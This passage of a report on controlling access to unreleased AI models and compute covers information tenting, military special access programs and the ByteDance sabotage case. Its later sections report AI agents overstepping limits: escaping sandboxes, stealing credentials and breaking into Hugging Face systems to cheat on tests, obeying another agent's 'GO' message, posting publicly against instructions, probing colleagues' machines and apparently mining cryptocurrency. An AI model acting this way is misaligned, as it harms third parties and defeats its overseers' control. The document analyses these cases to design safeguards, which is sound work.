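The group of volunteers can be small. If users choose between two answers and the models are about equally good, 2,400 independent votes give a margin of error of about two percentage points. If 5% of the customers in the example volunteer and send a typical share of the traffic, they make 2,000 requests an hour. If one in ten of those requests leads to a vote, the laboratory collects 2,400 votes in 12 hours. Volunteers may differ from other customers, so the result might not hold for everyone, but that seems a minor drawback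 of asking customers first.

Participants should know in advance that an experimental model may answer some of their requests, and they should be able to decline. They don't need its name until the test is over. Everyone in the test receives the same notice, so the notice shouldn't favour either model. Customers who have checked one version for a sensitive use, such as in a hospital, should be able to stay on it.

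Users should be told immediately when they are switched to a weaker model, because they may be about to rely on its answer. Someone who asks Fable to review a program and unknowingly gets a worse review may ship a bug that the review missed. The best argument for secrecy is that attackers who see a notice also learn that they have triggered the classifier, and can reword the request until it passes. Anthropic defended its hidden limits by saying that they avoided helping the people most willing to break its rules. But people whom the classifier flags by mistake can't complain about a restriction they can't see. At a rate of 0.03%, ten million requests would include 3,000 weakened answers, and only Anthropic could have found the errors among them. OpenAI's account-level checks suggest a better way to deal with repeated probing, since a provider can count the flags on an account and restrict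 it openly.

Some models don't belong in a blind test with the public. If a laboratory is withholding Heron because it is unusually good at breaking into computers, a random 1% of customers may include the people the laboratory is worried about. They could use Heron's answers without knowing which model had produced them.

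## Insiders, restricted projects at OpenAI and the ByteDance intern

Laboratories hide some unreleased models from their own employees as well as from customers. OpenAI uses a practice called information tenting, which limits each project to staff cleared for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, people working on o1, a reasoning model developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a slightly looser rule, which restricted discussion only in communal office spaces.

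Both accounts summarise the same Financial Times article from July 2025, so their agreement adds little. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the article relied on several unnamed people close to OpenAI. They said that OpenAI tightened its security faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI suspected of imitating its own. OpenAI said that it was not responding to any specific incident. DeepSeek's release can't have been the original reason, because OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* dates the start of the effort to 2024, and the tent around o1 also predates the release.

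Some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, and OpenAI has since refined the approach. The complaint fits a single grant of access to everything, which gives some people more than their work requires and can shut out others who need to know a little. An engineer who maintains the software that counts tokens for all of a laboratory's models might not learn that Heron, the invented unreleased model, writes unusually long answers until her software breaks.

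Tenting also covers conversations, which no gateway can block, but a laboratory can help people follow the rule. If it records who has discovery permission for Heron, a team member could look up a colleague before mentioning the model. The lookup should work only for people who already know about Heron, since otherwise anyone could use it to find out which projects exist.

### Secret programmes in the US military

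The US Department of Defense has much longer experience with projects that most of its own staff are not allowed to know about. It calls them special access programs and protects them more strictly than other information at the same classification level. Its *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) distinguishes them by who may know they exist. The comparisons with AI models in the last column are approximate.

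| Programme | Who may know that it exists | Closest case at a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Anyone, though the details are classified | Claude Mythos Preview after its announcement |
| Unacknowledged | Only people authorised to know | Heron, inside a tent |
| Waived | Only people authorised to know, with tighter limits on reporting to Congress | A model that executives disclose to only a few board members |

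The intelligence agencies have a similar system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*, many of their programmes have unclassified names but secret content, and others are known only to authorised people.

To join a special access program, a candidate must be nominated by someone who already has access, hold a security clearance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept that they may be given a random polygraph test. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits access to the minimum number of people necessary, all of whom must have a need to know and contribute to running or overseeing the programme. The department keeps one authoritative record of who has access, and its central office tells the offices that manage the programmes about every suspension, revocation and reinstatement. A laboratory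 that keeps separate access lists for its catalogue, gateway and cluster has no equivalent system.

The military also separates knowing about a capability from being allowed to use it, which is a good precedent for separating discovery permission from routing permission. In a step called inclusion, commanders and their planners learn about a secret capability but get no authority to deploy it. A further decision, called apportionment, lets commanders plan with the capability and determines who must approve its use. The rules require programme offices to share information as well as restrict it. They must tell planners about a capability as soon as the department expects it to have an operational effect within the next 36 months.

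One of the department's rules would be risky for models. Anyone with access to a programme automatically gets access to the programmes below it, unless the central office makes an exception. If a laboratory applied this rule to Heron, everyone with access to Heron would also get access to each new version trained from it. That would be convenient for most versions, but access to a version that had learned to design pathogens should require a new decision.

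Intensive secrecy seemed to foster mismanagement in these programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), which cites multibillion-dollar failures such as the A-12 naval aircraft. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the system was harming the national security it was meant to support. The federation heard such concerns less often by 2013, partly because the Pentagon had standardised how it ran the programmes, but it could not tell whether they had become more successful.

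Congress has kept some oversight even of waived programmes. The department may tell the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of each defence and intelligence committee, along with the staff directors and one security manager. For ordinary special access programmes, *10 USC 119*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires a yearly report to the defence committees, with a short description of each programme in the budget and its actual cost in every year so far. The equivalent for a laboratory would be a report to its board listing every secret model and the compute spent on it.

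### The ByteDance intern

A tent keeps people out of a project but does little to protect it from someone authorized to work on it. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged AI training at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. According to Fortune (2024), the posts said the intern injected code and altered parameters on a group of processors, causing up to $10 million in damage. Some posts added that the intern attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless".

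ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with training, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. But it rejected the rumours about the scale of the damage. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* summarises those rumours as losses of millions of dollars involving thousands of processors.

In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern, a doctoral student called Tian Keyu, in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. The company demanded 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleges that Tian tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company had allocated resources. It says he disrupted a research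 project in its commercialisation technology team but did not affect its official projects or other business.

Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) calls it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much money. ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit. These reports all predate any ruling, and it is unclear whether the court has since ruled, so the accounts of what Tian did and why are still ByteDance's claims. The size of the loss is also disputed, since the rumoured figure was about nine times what the company later demanded.

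Tian was also a successful researcher. In December 2024 a paper on image generation, with Tian as the first of five authors, won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department published it with Peking University, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*. The award suggests that he had good reason to use ByteDance's processors, though it has no bearing on whether he tampered with anyone's code. A manager reviewing his access that summer would probably have approved it.

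If ByteDance's account is right, neither secrecy nor a routing check would have helped, because the accused intern worked for the company and knew about the project. A quota probably wouldn't have helped either. Suppose ten researchers share training code, and each uses a full quota of 1,000 processor-hours a week, at an invented price of $2 an hour. One of them changes the code so that 30% of everyone's runs produce useless results. Over nine weeks the team loses 27,000 processor-hours, worth $54,000, plus the time people spend looking for errors in their own work. The saboteur never exceeds his quota, and nine-tenths of the wasted hours are recorded under his colleagues' names.

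A compute permission should therefore state how much compute a person may use, which jobs they may start, stop or change, and whether they may edit code that other people's jobs depend on. In the example, the saboteur needed his 1,000 hours, but he didn't need to be able to change everyone's training code without review.

### Controls on people with valid access

*Two-person approval*, in which one employee proposes an action and another must approve it before it takes effect, can prevent some of this misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial recommended locks that need two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust could open them. For training code, the second person would read each change before it reached the shared version. A reviewer who understood the code might well catch a line that randomly altered parameters, although a careful saboteur could disguise it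 as an ordinary mistake.

Requiring approval for every job would take far too much time. If 100 researchers each start 20 jobs a day and each approval takes five minutes, reviewers will spend 167 hours a day on them, which is full-time work for about 21 people. They would soon approve requests without reading them. If only 1% of the jobs needed approval, because they use a lot of compute or change something that other people rely on, reviewers would have 20 requests a day, which would take 100 minutes in total.

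*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive process among different roles, so that nobody can complete it alone. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) applies this to granting access. A security officer reviews each nomination and makes a recommendation, but a different official decides. An officer who recommends refusal must give additional justification, which may discourage refusals. At a laboratory, the manager who wants an engineer on the Heron team shouldn't also approve her access, and whoever sets the quotas shouldn't be able to raise their own.

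People outside the team should also control the audit log. The ByteDance intern is rumoured to have sat in on the meetings about the sabotage. Whether or not this is true, an investigation should not depend on records that the affected team can edit. The log should record each change to shared code and running jobs, as well as each request to a model. Two-person approval and separation of duties can both fail if people collude, but they force a saboteur to recruit a colleague, who may report him.

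*Time-limited access* expires unless somebody renews it. OpenAI's AccessManager tool, mentioned in the first section, grants access this way. Expiry helps with a common problem, which is that employees collect rights as they change teams. A new manager makes sure that they get the access they need, but nobody has much reason to remove what they had before. An engineer who gets access to three unreleased models on each team can use 12 by the time she joins her fourth, though she needs only three. If her rights expire after 90 days, she loses the old ones within three months of each move. Time limits wouldn't have stopped the tampering alleged at ByteDance, which happened during the internship.

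Renewals take work too. If 500 employees each have access to three models, managers will receive 1,500 renewal requests every 90 days and may approve them in bulk. Showing managers when each person last used the model would help, as would letting unused access expire without asking anyone.

*Emergency access* is for cases in which waiting for approval would do more harm than skipping it. Suppose Heron starts sending one team's answers to another at 3 am, and the only engineer awake doesn't have permission to change its servers. She could activate an emergency role that works immediately, lasts an hour and alerts the security team. The next working day, somebody else would review what she did. The role shouldn't let her turn off the log or give herself permanent rights. If engineers use it every week, the normal approval process is probably too slow, and the laboratory should speed it up before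 the emergency role becomes the usual way to get access.

Laboratories have also described controls that apply to the models themselves. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes OpenAI on Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI said it was adding isolated testing environments for its more capable models. It had also begun monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent for risky actions, including during training and evaluation. Isolation can limit people as well, because a researcher confined to one test environment can't interfere with jobs in another. The monitoring is aimed mainly at the model's behaviour, and might miss an employee who quietly edits the training code. (AI agents with the same access as staff are the subject of the next section.)

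### Safety staff outside the tent

Secrecy can exclude the people who are supposed to find problems. A safety researcher who has never heard of Heron can't ask whether anyone has tested it for deception, object to its deployment, or notice that a result from another model should worry the Heron team. The team might invite her in, but that is their decision, and people under pressure to finish a model may not want to add a critic.

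The Pentagon's rules contain some possible remedies. Overseeing a programme is a valid reason for access, just as working on it is. Each year the department also approves a list of people whose positions give them access to every special access program, so they can't be excluded from any one of them. A laboratory could similarly give several safety posts discovery permission for all its unreleased models. The people in those posts would see each model's name, purpose, training status and test results. They wouldn't need to call a model until they had a test to run, and could then request routing permission and a small quota.

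Such people would be attractive targets for spies because each would know about every project. This risk is a reason to keep the group small and limit what they can do with the models, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to each project. Five people with read-only access to the complete list seem a smaller risk than a model that nobody outside its own team has examined.

The laboratory also needs a deadline for telling the safety staff. If the team adds Heron to the list only when it is ready for release, the safety staff may find that hundreds of colleagues have been using it for months. It would be better for the scheduler to refuse any large training run until the model is on the list. That would enforce the promise to inform the safety team, though somebody could still evade the check by describing Heron as a new version of an older model.

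Compartments also slow down ordinary research. Two teams may solve the same problem, or one may spend weeks on an idea that the other has already found useless. If a team of eight loses three weeks this way, that is 24 person-weeks of work, and nobody will notice the loss because neither team knows about the other. When Pentagon officials decide who needs to know about a programme meant to be shared widely, they consider whether a candidate could help related programmes work together. They ignore that benefit for the most sensitive programmes. Laboratories could likewise consider it for a routine new version and ignore it for a model with dangerous capabilities.

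A tent should close once the reason for it no longer applies. The Pentagon reviews every special access program annually to check whether it still needs the extra protection, but tents for AI models should be reviewed more often. As soon as a model launches, the laboratory can usually stop keeping its existence secret, but it may have good reason to keep protecting the training methods.

### Raising concerns about a secret model

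Employees who know about a secret model may have nobody they can safely talk to about it. The usual advice is to tell a manager, but the manager may be responsible for the project. Colleagues elsewhere in the company, including those who normally handle complaints, may not be allowed to know the model exists.

The Pentagon has separate channels for reporting fraud, waste, abuse and corruption in special access programs, and forbids people to report these through ordinary channels. Its security manual requires every facility that handles the programs to display the contact details prominently. Nobody has to consult management or get its approval before reporting. A laboratory could copy most of this by appointing a few people who may be told about any model and who don't report to the executives in charge of building it.

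People on a small restricted project can't easily complain anonymously. If only 12 people know about Heron, a complaint that mentions one of its test results must have come from one of them, and the log of who opened those results may narrow the search to two or three. A manager can therefore identify a critic using the same records that a laboratory uses to investigate sabotage. Someone outside the project should have to approve any search of the log, and the laboratory should log the searches too.

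*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers with direct knowledge of the matter feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

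OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The article is good evidence that some people with knowledge of these models have serious concerns, and were willing to take them to a reporter. It is weaker evidence about secrecy inside the laboratories. The researchers who described the models evidently knew about them, so their fears don't establish that tenting had kept safety staff in the dark. People also talk to reporters for many reasons, and doing so doesn't prove that they had tried an internal channel and got nowhere. (A later section covers legal protection for those who report concerns outside the company.)

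Mills also reports a debate about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of her article, adds that researchers warn internal testing and use also carry risks. Anthropic similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

If laboratories take that course, employees will need a way to raise concerns even more than they do now. When a model launches after three months, outside researchers, journalists and annoyed customers soon find many of the faults that its developers missed. If it never launches, only the people the laboratory has let into the project and any outsiders it invites will examine it.

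## AI agents as users of internal models and compute

A model restricted to internal use can still reach systems it was not meant to access when it runs as an agent. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. One was a research model that OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used and it never intended to release. During the tests, agents got past their isolation, obtained credentials and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face that were outside their assignments.

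OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding answers to the exercises. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have because the company wanted to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and connected the two the next day.

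Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's first statements left open whether unnamed models took part. In its August account, OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Calling a model and what it may reach

GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale that month, while very few people could call the research model. Agents running on each model got into Hugging Face's systems. The rules about who could use each model did not affect this, because what the agents could reach depended on the environment they ran in.

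A laboratory therefore needs one policy for who may call a model and another for what the model may reach when it acts, such as files, machines, websites and other models. Restricting who may call the model does not restrict what it can reach. Suppose 12 people may call Heron, the invented unreleased model, and each Heron agent can reach 200 machines. If the laboratory cuts the list to two people, each agent can still reach 200 machines. If it instead opens Heron to 2,000 people through a chat window without tools, the model can reach nothing beyond the conversation.

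The number of people who may call a model is a poor guide to the number of agents they will start, since one researcher can start thousands for an evaluation. A short list of callers still has some value because fewer people will usually start fewer agents.

Both policies apply when an agent calls another model. If an agent running on Heron sends a request to Ibis, the laboratory's other unreleased model, the agent's policy must allow it to reach Ibis, and Ibis's policy must allow calls from that agent. A gateway that checks only whether the engineer behind the agent may use Ibis will approve that engineer's agent even if its task has nothing to do with Ibis.

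Agents can also mistake one another's messages for permission. In July the agents exchanged notes on an improvised message board. OpenAI describes one agent that questioned whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned that "GO authorization arrived" and carried on, although the other agent had no authority to approve anything. Some agents read the same board and refused to take part.

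OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That should help, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on every agent to judge correctly who may approve what. The decision point should store the approvals, and the systems an agent tries to use should check them there directly. Even a convincing message from another agent would then not affect whether access is granted.

### OpenAI's response

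OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted research access to it. Forlini thought this could mean OpenAI had slowed or stopped its research in this area. Withdrawing the model stopped calls to one dangerous model, but another capable model in the same environment might have reached the same systems, so OpenAI also had to change the environment.

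The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report limits outbound connections to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through other services, except for a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks. Other controls are meant to prevent a workload from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges (rights an account holds even when it doesn't need them) and removed potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

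The plan also sets a common baseline for monitoring identity and access, networks, and the control plane (the systems that start, stop and configure everything else). The common baseline matters because an agent's activity may look harmless in any one of these areas. A login, an outside connection and a new machine can each have an innocent explanation, but they deserve a closer look when all three come from the same evaluation within ten minutes.

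OpenAI is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. These tools depend on good labels. To stop every agent running Heron on one set of exercises, responders must be able to identify those agents. If all the agents use one service account, responders may have to shut down everything or spend the first hour sorting harmless agents from dangerous ones.

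Monitoring takes time even when it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acts once a second might therefore take 3,600 actions in the hour before it is paused. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

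OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors weren't running on these evaluations in July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on the same incident, after improving them knowing what had happened. The test is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

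OpenAI's plan calls for several independent layers of protection, so that one compromised service doesn't open the rest. This complicates the case for a single decision point. An agent that took control of a shared decision point could approve its own requests, but a firewall with separate rules and administrators would still block the connection. One written policy can cover both directions of permission, but a laboratory should use controls independent of the decision point to enforce at least part of the limit on what agents may reach.

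### A long-running model with its owner's access

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) identifies it as the model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company had given a limited group of staff access to it and monitored its use. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

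In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment where it ran) and then made a public submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several contestants had already copied the method.

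A list of approved callers does not prevent this, since the person who started the test was presumably allowed to do so. An agent that can post in public can also reveal a model that the laboratory is trying to hide. If a Heron agent signed its submission "heron-0412", everyone following the contest would learn the model's name.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after examining it. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in that time.

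OpenAI also replayed some earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. These results are encouraging, but there were few sessions, the replays couldn't reproduce each one exactly, and OpenAI graded its own results.

Letting the user resume a paused session is convenient, because most users will know whether an odd action makes sense. But the user also wants the result more than anyone else, and so may resume too readily. A laboratory could let users dismiss minor alerts but require someone else to approve a restart after a serious one, as it might for a sensitive action by an employee.

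In one of the actions that the safeguards missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started exploring other machines. It got into machines assigned to its owner, the employee it was working for, and tried but failed to get into machines that belonged to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for it to do either. The boundary between employees held, but nothing kept the agent out of machines that its owner could use and its task did not require.

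### An identity for each agent

Instead of letting an agent run on an engineer's credential, with all her rights, a laboratory could give it an identity of its own, with rights that it derives from hers but limits to the task. Suppose she asks an agent to test Heron on 500 coding problems:

1. The identity service creates "agent-381" and records who started it, which model it runs on and what its task is.
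2. The decision point lets agent-381 call Heron, read the 500 problems and write to one results folder. The engineer must hold each of these rights herself, but the agent gets none of her others.
3. The rights expire when the task ends or at 6 pm, whichever comes first.
4. If agent-381 starts another agent, the new one gets its own identity, which names agent-381 as its parent. It can have the same rights or fewer, and they can't expire later than the parent's.

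If agent-381 now tries to use one of the engineer's other machines, it is denied access and the log records its identity. Responders can also shut down agent-381 and every agent descended from it. They must also stop any jobs those agents have sent to the scheduler, which is possible only if each job carries the identity of the agent that submitted it.

The July evaluations suggest that making access rights expire would have been worthwhile. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the correct answer by cheating, because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Continuing gained them nothing on the test, and an access right that expired after 24 hours would have cut the attacks short.

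Other agents were stuck on exercises that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. An expiry time also stops an agent that has not learned to do so.

But expiry would only have partly worked here, because agents left notes that let later ones continue their work. The laboratory also has to limit where agents can write, and which of those places other agents can read. A one-day limit would also defeat the purpose of a test meant to measure what a model can do in a week. It seems reasonable to set the limit for each task and require a person outside the test to approve an extension.

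Agents with separate identities can still steal one another's credentials, so the laboratory should bind each credential to one sandbox, as it would bind an employee's key to one machine. The service that issues identities needs extra protection, since an agent that controlled it could create any number of new agents.

Refused requests are as useful a warning sign with agents as with stolen keys. According to Forlini, Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. A laboratory could automatically pause an agent after it is refused resources unrelated to its task several times. A single refusal would not be enough, because engineers sometimes forget to grant access to something the task needs.

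### Alibaba's report of cryptocurrency mining

Agents can also misuse compute that a laboratory has set aside for their work. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, introduces the agent model ROME and reports that an agent used training processors to mine cryptocurrency. This took compute away from training and raised costs. The team says that the prompts contained no request for mining and that the tasks did not require it.

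Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The researchers at first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a break-in or a badly configured network. When the alerts recurred over several runs, the researchers compared the times of the alerts with logs of the agent's actions. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to it.

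This was a sensible way to investigate, and it makes an outside intruder less likely. But the paper's account includes no log entries, no count of the runs affected and no figure for the processor time lost. The comparison concerned network traffic, and the paper offers no separate evidence that the processors did any mining. The text of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the agent as "attempting" to mine, which is more cautious than the headline or the paper.

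It isn't clear which model was responsible. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* names ROME. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and that would fit ROME. But it describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, and other models, including Claude and a larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family, produced much of that data. The agent's reason for mining is even less clear. It may have sought money or computing power for some purpose, or started a mining program as part of a security exercise that it had misunderstood.

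If the report is accurate, a limit on the number of processors would not have prevented the problem. Suppose an approved training run has 64 processors, and an agent diverts four of them to mining. The meter still shows 64 processors in use by an approved run. The permission would also have to specify which programs may run on the processors, and the scheduler or the machines would have to enforce that rule.

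The team's system for running agents gives each one a sandbox with its own network rules, but the first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall. This somewhat supports OpenAI's view that layers of protection should be independent. The team responded by creating examples of risky tasks and safe ways to complete them, which it used in later training. This training may make an agent less likely to start mining, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the processors if it tries.

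### One limit for six agents

An agent can get around its compute quota by starting more agents, unless the quota covers them too. Suppose an engineer limits agent-381 to 100 processor-hours, and it starts five other agents. If each of those has its own limit of 100, the six agents can use 600 processor-hours in total.

| Arrangement | Most that the six agents can use | Most if each of the five starts five more |
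|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets its own limit of 100 | 600 units | 3,100 units |
| All the agents share one limit of 100 | 100 units | 100 units |

In the first arrangement, the engineer approves 100 units but may be billed for 600, even though no agent has exceeded its limit. If each of the five added agents starts five more, there are 31 agents (1 + 5 + 25) and the total can reach 3,100 units. A cap on the number of agents would help, but the engineer would have to guess how many a task needs.

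Agent-381 can divide the limit in advance, keeping 25 units and giving each of the others 15. This stops the five from using up one another's units, but one may run out while another has units to spare. Alternatively, all six can draw on the same 100 units as needed. This wastes less, but one faulty agent could use up all the units before the others finish. For most tasks, a common pool with a maximum for each agent is probably best.

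The scheduler for a common pool should also reserve units before a job starts and return any that the job doesn't use. Suppose the six agents have used 90 of 100 units, and each requests a ten-unit job at the same moment. If the scheduler only compares each request with the total used so far, it will approve all six jobs and bring the total to 150. With reservations, the first request would take the last ten units, and the scheduler would refuse the other five.

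The limit also has to cover indirect use. If one of the agents asks Heron a question or has another service run a test, the compute used should count against the same 100 units. Otherwise, an agent with no units left could continue by having other services do its work. An agent that reaches the limit should save its results and stop. It may ask for more compute, but only a person should be able to grant it, because the limit wouldn't restrict an agent that could raise it for its own family.

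Even a shared limit works only for agents that the system knows are related. OpenAI found that the July agents pooled work and computing power across evaluations that were supposed to be separate. If 50 evaluations have 100 units of compute each and their agents cooperate, they can spend 5,000 units on a single goal while every evaluation stays within its limit. A quota on the total wouldn't help, because the laboratory has approved all 5,000 units. The laboratory would have to keep the evaluations apart by giving them no shared place to leave messages, and halt the whole group if agents with different tasks started working on the same one.

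## What laws and standards require, and how access is audited

Laboratories adopted most of the controls described so far voluntarily. Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have set rules for the most capable AI models, but these deal mainly with the theft of model weights and catastrophic accidents. None clearly requires a laboratory to check who may call an unreleased model, and none limits how much compute a person may use on one. The rules do require laboratories to tell a few outsiders about the risks of their models, including some models used internally.

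### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers access. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the full text on an unofficial website.

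Signatories to the Code promise to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Each must decide which outside and inside attackers its defences should stop. The Code describes an outside attacker roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It counts both people and AI models as insiders. Signatories don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

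The Code protects "unreleased model parameters", which appears to mean any weights that the public can't download. By that definition, the weights behind ChatGPT are unreleased, even though anyone can use the model.

This matters for the measure that comes closest to a routing permission. Signatories should explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access to these weights through an interface, and recheck the authorisations at least every six months. If sending a prompt counted as such access, a contractor whom nobody had assigned to Claude Mythos Preview should not have been able to call it in April 2026. But a laboratory would then also have to authorise every customer of its public models individually, which the drafters can hardly have intended. The measure more likely covers staff and software that can reach the weights themselves. (One detail points the other way.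 The Code also suggests limiting the rate of output from these interfaces, which would make sense for one that returns a model's answers.)

That suggestion is also the closest the Code comes to a compute permission, but its stated purpose is to make weights harder to copy out. An employee could stay within the limit and still spend a whole team's budget on Heron, the fictional unreleased model from earlier sections.

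The Code's general security measures may help more with ordinary calls. They include restrictions on sharing accounts and devices, and the zero trust architecture described in NIST's guidance. The Code lists both as ways to keep intruders off the network and does not mention hiding one model from people already on it.

The Code's measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change the weights, isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves out, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The data checks could easily miss tampering with code, which is what ByteDance accused its intern of.

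The provision for outside assurance is limited. Signatories should commission regular independent security reviews if their own expertise is inadequate, but a laboratory may well judge that its expertise is adequate. Signatories may also replace most of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, but they must justify this to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

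The AI Office normally receives a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, so a model that stays inside the laboratory may never have its own report. But the report on a released model must describe the developer's plans for developing that model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. The office could learn from this that a model like Heron was coming, though perhaps not its name.

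Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can request information and access to models. Officials who obtain information about a model gain something like discovery permission. To test the model, they also need routing permission and some compute.

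### RAND's levels measure theft

Signatories must report how far their security matches relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 report on model weights as an example. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably stop. These attackers range from amateurs at the first level to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. The ten professionals described in the Code closely resemble the attackers at RAND's third level.

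All five RAND levels concern the theft of weights. A laboratory could protect Heron's weights to the fifth level and still let any employee with a valid key call the model through its gateway. A laboratory that reports a RAND level should therefore describe its controls on use separately.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share much of their text. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They do not otherwise regulate compute.

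The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore enforce a developer's promise to check every request to an unreleased model, but the law does not require developers to make that promise.

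Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't request them. The law does not require the developer to name each model in a summary or state how many people can call it.

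California also treats outside testers differently from customers. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a laboratory can let a vendor's 30 evaluators use Heron without publishing the transparency report that deployment would require.

Most of the incidents in earlier sections would not be reportable under California law, because unauthorised access counts only if someone gains access to the weights and death or injury results. As far as anyone knows, neither the Mythos case nor the leak of xAI keys met both conditions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, since a model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable in some circumstances. The attack fits better under the EU Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

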